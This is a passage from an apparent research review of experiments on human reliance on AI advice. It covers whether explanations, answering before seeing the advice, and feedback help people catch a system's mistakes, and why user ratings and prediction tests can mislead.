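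The meta-analyses neither confirm nor refute the idea. Haag found an added effect of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) for explanations that show the influence of input features, 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) for examples, and −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) for counterfactuals. The differences between the three could be due to chance (p = 0.49). The type of explanation is also a poor guide to how much effort checking takes, since examples can make checking easy in a task about meals but leave it hard in one about defendants.

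Haag reaches a similar view and argues that an explanation's usefulness depends on how well it fits the task. This is plausible, but the analysis did not rate the fit in each experiment, so it can't show that a better fit leads to better decisions. Unless fit is rated in advance, people could use it to explain any result.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking people for their own answer first may also reduce over-reliance. Suppose a person answers 70% of two-option questions correctly and the system answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 62 of 100 questions, and 56 of those shared answers will be right. On the other 38, the system will be right 24 times and the person 14 times.

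The person now knows which 38 questions need another look. Someone who sees the advice from the start may never notice these disagreements, because the system's answer can seem obvious once they have read it. But answering first doesn't show who is right. If the person always gives way, they will score 80%, the same as the system, and if they never do, they will score 70%. To beat the system, they have to keep more of their 14 correct answers than of their 24 wrong ones. An explanation that makes checking easy would be most useful here.

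Having people answer first has two drawbacks. They have to do the whole task every time, so the system no longer saves any work, and they may become attached to their first answer. Haag cites a suggestion by Wang and colleagues that explanations can encourage people to drop an early guess and consider alternatives. If so, an explanation would be more valuable after a first answer than before it.

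Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, recorded more details about the design of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected in 2024. For 114 of the 370 effect sizes, people decided alone before they could revise their answer with the system's help. For 236, they saw the system's output while deciding. The average team did worse than the person or the system alone, whichever was better, even though many experiments had people answer first. Teams that answered first may still have done better than the rest, but Berger and colleagues do not report separate results for the two procedures.

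Experimenters can also use such a procedure to measure what an explanation adds. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study that reveals information in stages, so that researchers can separate the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation. If a person corrects a wrong answer after seeing the prediction but before seeing the explanation, the explanation had no part in the correction. But people may decide more carefully in stages than at a glance, so an operator who sees everything at once might respond differently.

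### Learning from results

Most experiments give people little chance to learn when a system is reliable. Berger and colleagues examined 74 papers. In the typical experiment, people had one session with about 30 cases and no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included groups that did. An operator who works with the same robot for months has much more chance to learn when it is reliable.

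Feedback seemed to matter most when people also saw explanations. The researchers again compared each team with the better of the person and the system alone:

| Groups with explanations | Effect sizes | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The estimated difference was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Among teams without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback whether the system is reliable. For example, an operator might notice after 20 trips that the robot is usually wrong when it gives a reflection as its reason for stopping. To notice this, the operator needs explanations to know which stops the robot attributed to reflections, and feedback to know which of those stops were unnecessary.

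The evidence for this account is weak. None of the experiments gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the comparison is between experiments that also had different tasks and systems. Berger and colleagues checked 12 other features of the experiments one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But several differences could still act together, and 24 effect sizes are too few to separate their effects.

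The ten papers with feedback also include two, by Bansal and colleagues and by Alufaisan and colleagues, in which explanations added no clear benefit to the advice even though people learned the right answers. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations even made people more willing to accept wrong answers. Teams of people and the system did better than either alone, but they did so with or without explanations. The study may therefore have contributed to the positive average in the table without being evidence that explanations caused it. It used a system chosen to be about as accurate as the participants, which leaves more room for a team to beat both.

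Average scores could also hide some learning, because they combine people's first attempts with their last. For three of the experiments, Berger and colleagues had data on each case in order, and these showed that people gradually learned to follow the more accurate system only when they had informative signals to learn from. To test the combined effect of explanations and feedback, experimenters could divide people into four groups, given explanations, feedback, both or neither, and compare their decisions in the second half of the session.

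At work, feedback is often incomplete. An operator who cancels every trip that the robot explains badly never finds out which of those trips would have succeeded, so a wrong belief about the robot could last indefinitely. A company could avoid this by letting a few of the doubtful trips go ahead when a failure would do little harm.

### Why ratings and prediction tests are poor evidence

Users' preferences are an unreliable guide to which explanation is more useful. In the meal experiment, people preferred and trusted the rules more, although the examples were better at helping them find mistakes. Most people also preferred SySLLM's written summaries to video clips, but they did not identify agents more accurately with the summaries.

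Ratings can be wrong in this way because people who never learn the right answers can't tell whether an explanation helped or misled them. An explanation that shows a choice is difficult may be less pleasant to read than one that makes the choice seem simple, even if the first prevents more mistakes.

Tests in which people predict the system's answer are more objective, but they can mislead too. Suppose a program highlights words in red when they suggest a hotel review is fake and in green when they suggest it is real. Anyone could predict the program's answer almost perfectly by looking for the main colour, without reading the review or knowing whether it was fake. If they copied the program's answer every time, they would be exactly as accurate as the program at spotting fakes.

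Buçinca and colleagues, who call such tests proxy tasks, compared them with real decisions about the meals. According to the title of their paper, both proxy tasks and subjective measures "can be misleading". Haag excluded experiments that used prediction tests from the meta-analysis, because predicting a model's answer is a different task from finding the right one. Prediction tests are still useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether people can anticipate what a system will do. An operator who has to keep out of a robot's way needs to know where it will go, whether or not its route is good.

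*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* recommends that researchers measure how well people decide and recover from the system's errors, in addition to measuring their confidence and trust. For the flooded streets, measuring recovery would distinguish the two groups, which each made 74 correct decisions. People who saw only the advice overruled 6 of the system's 20 mistakes, while people who also saw explanations overruled 2.
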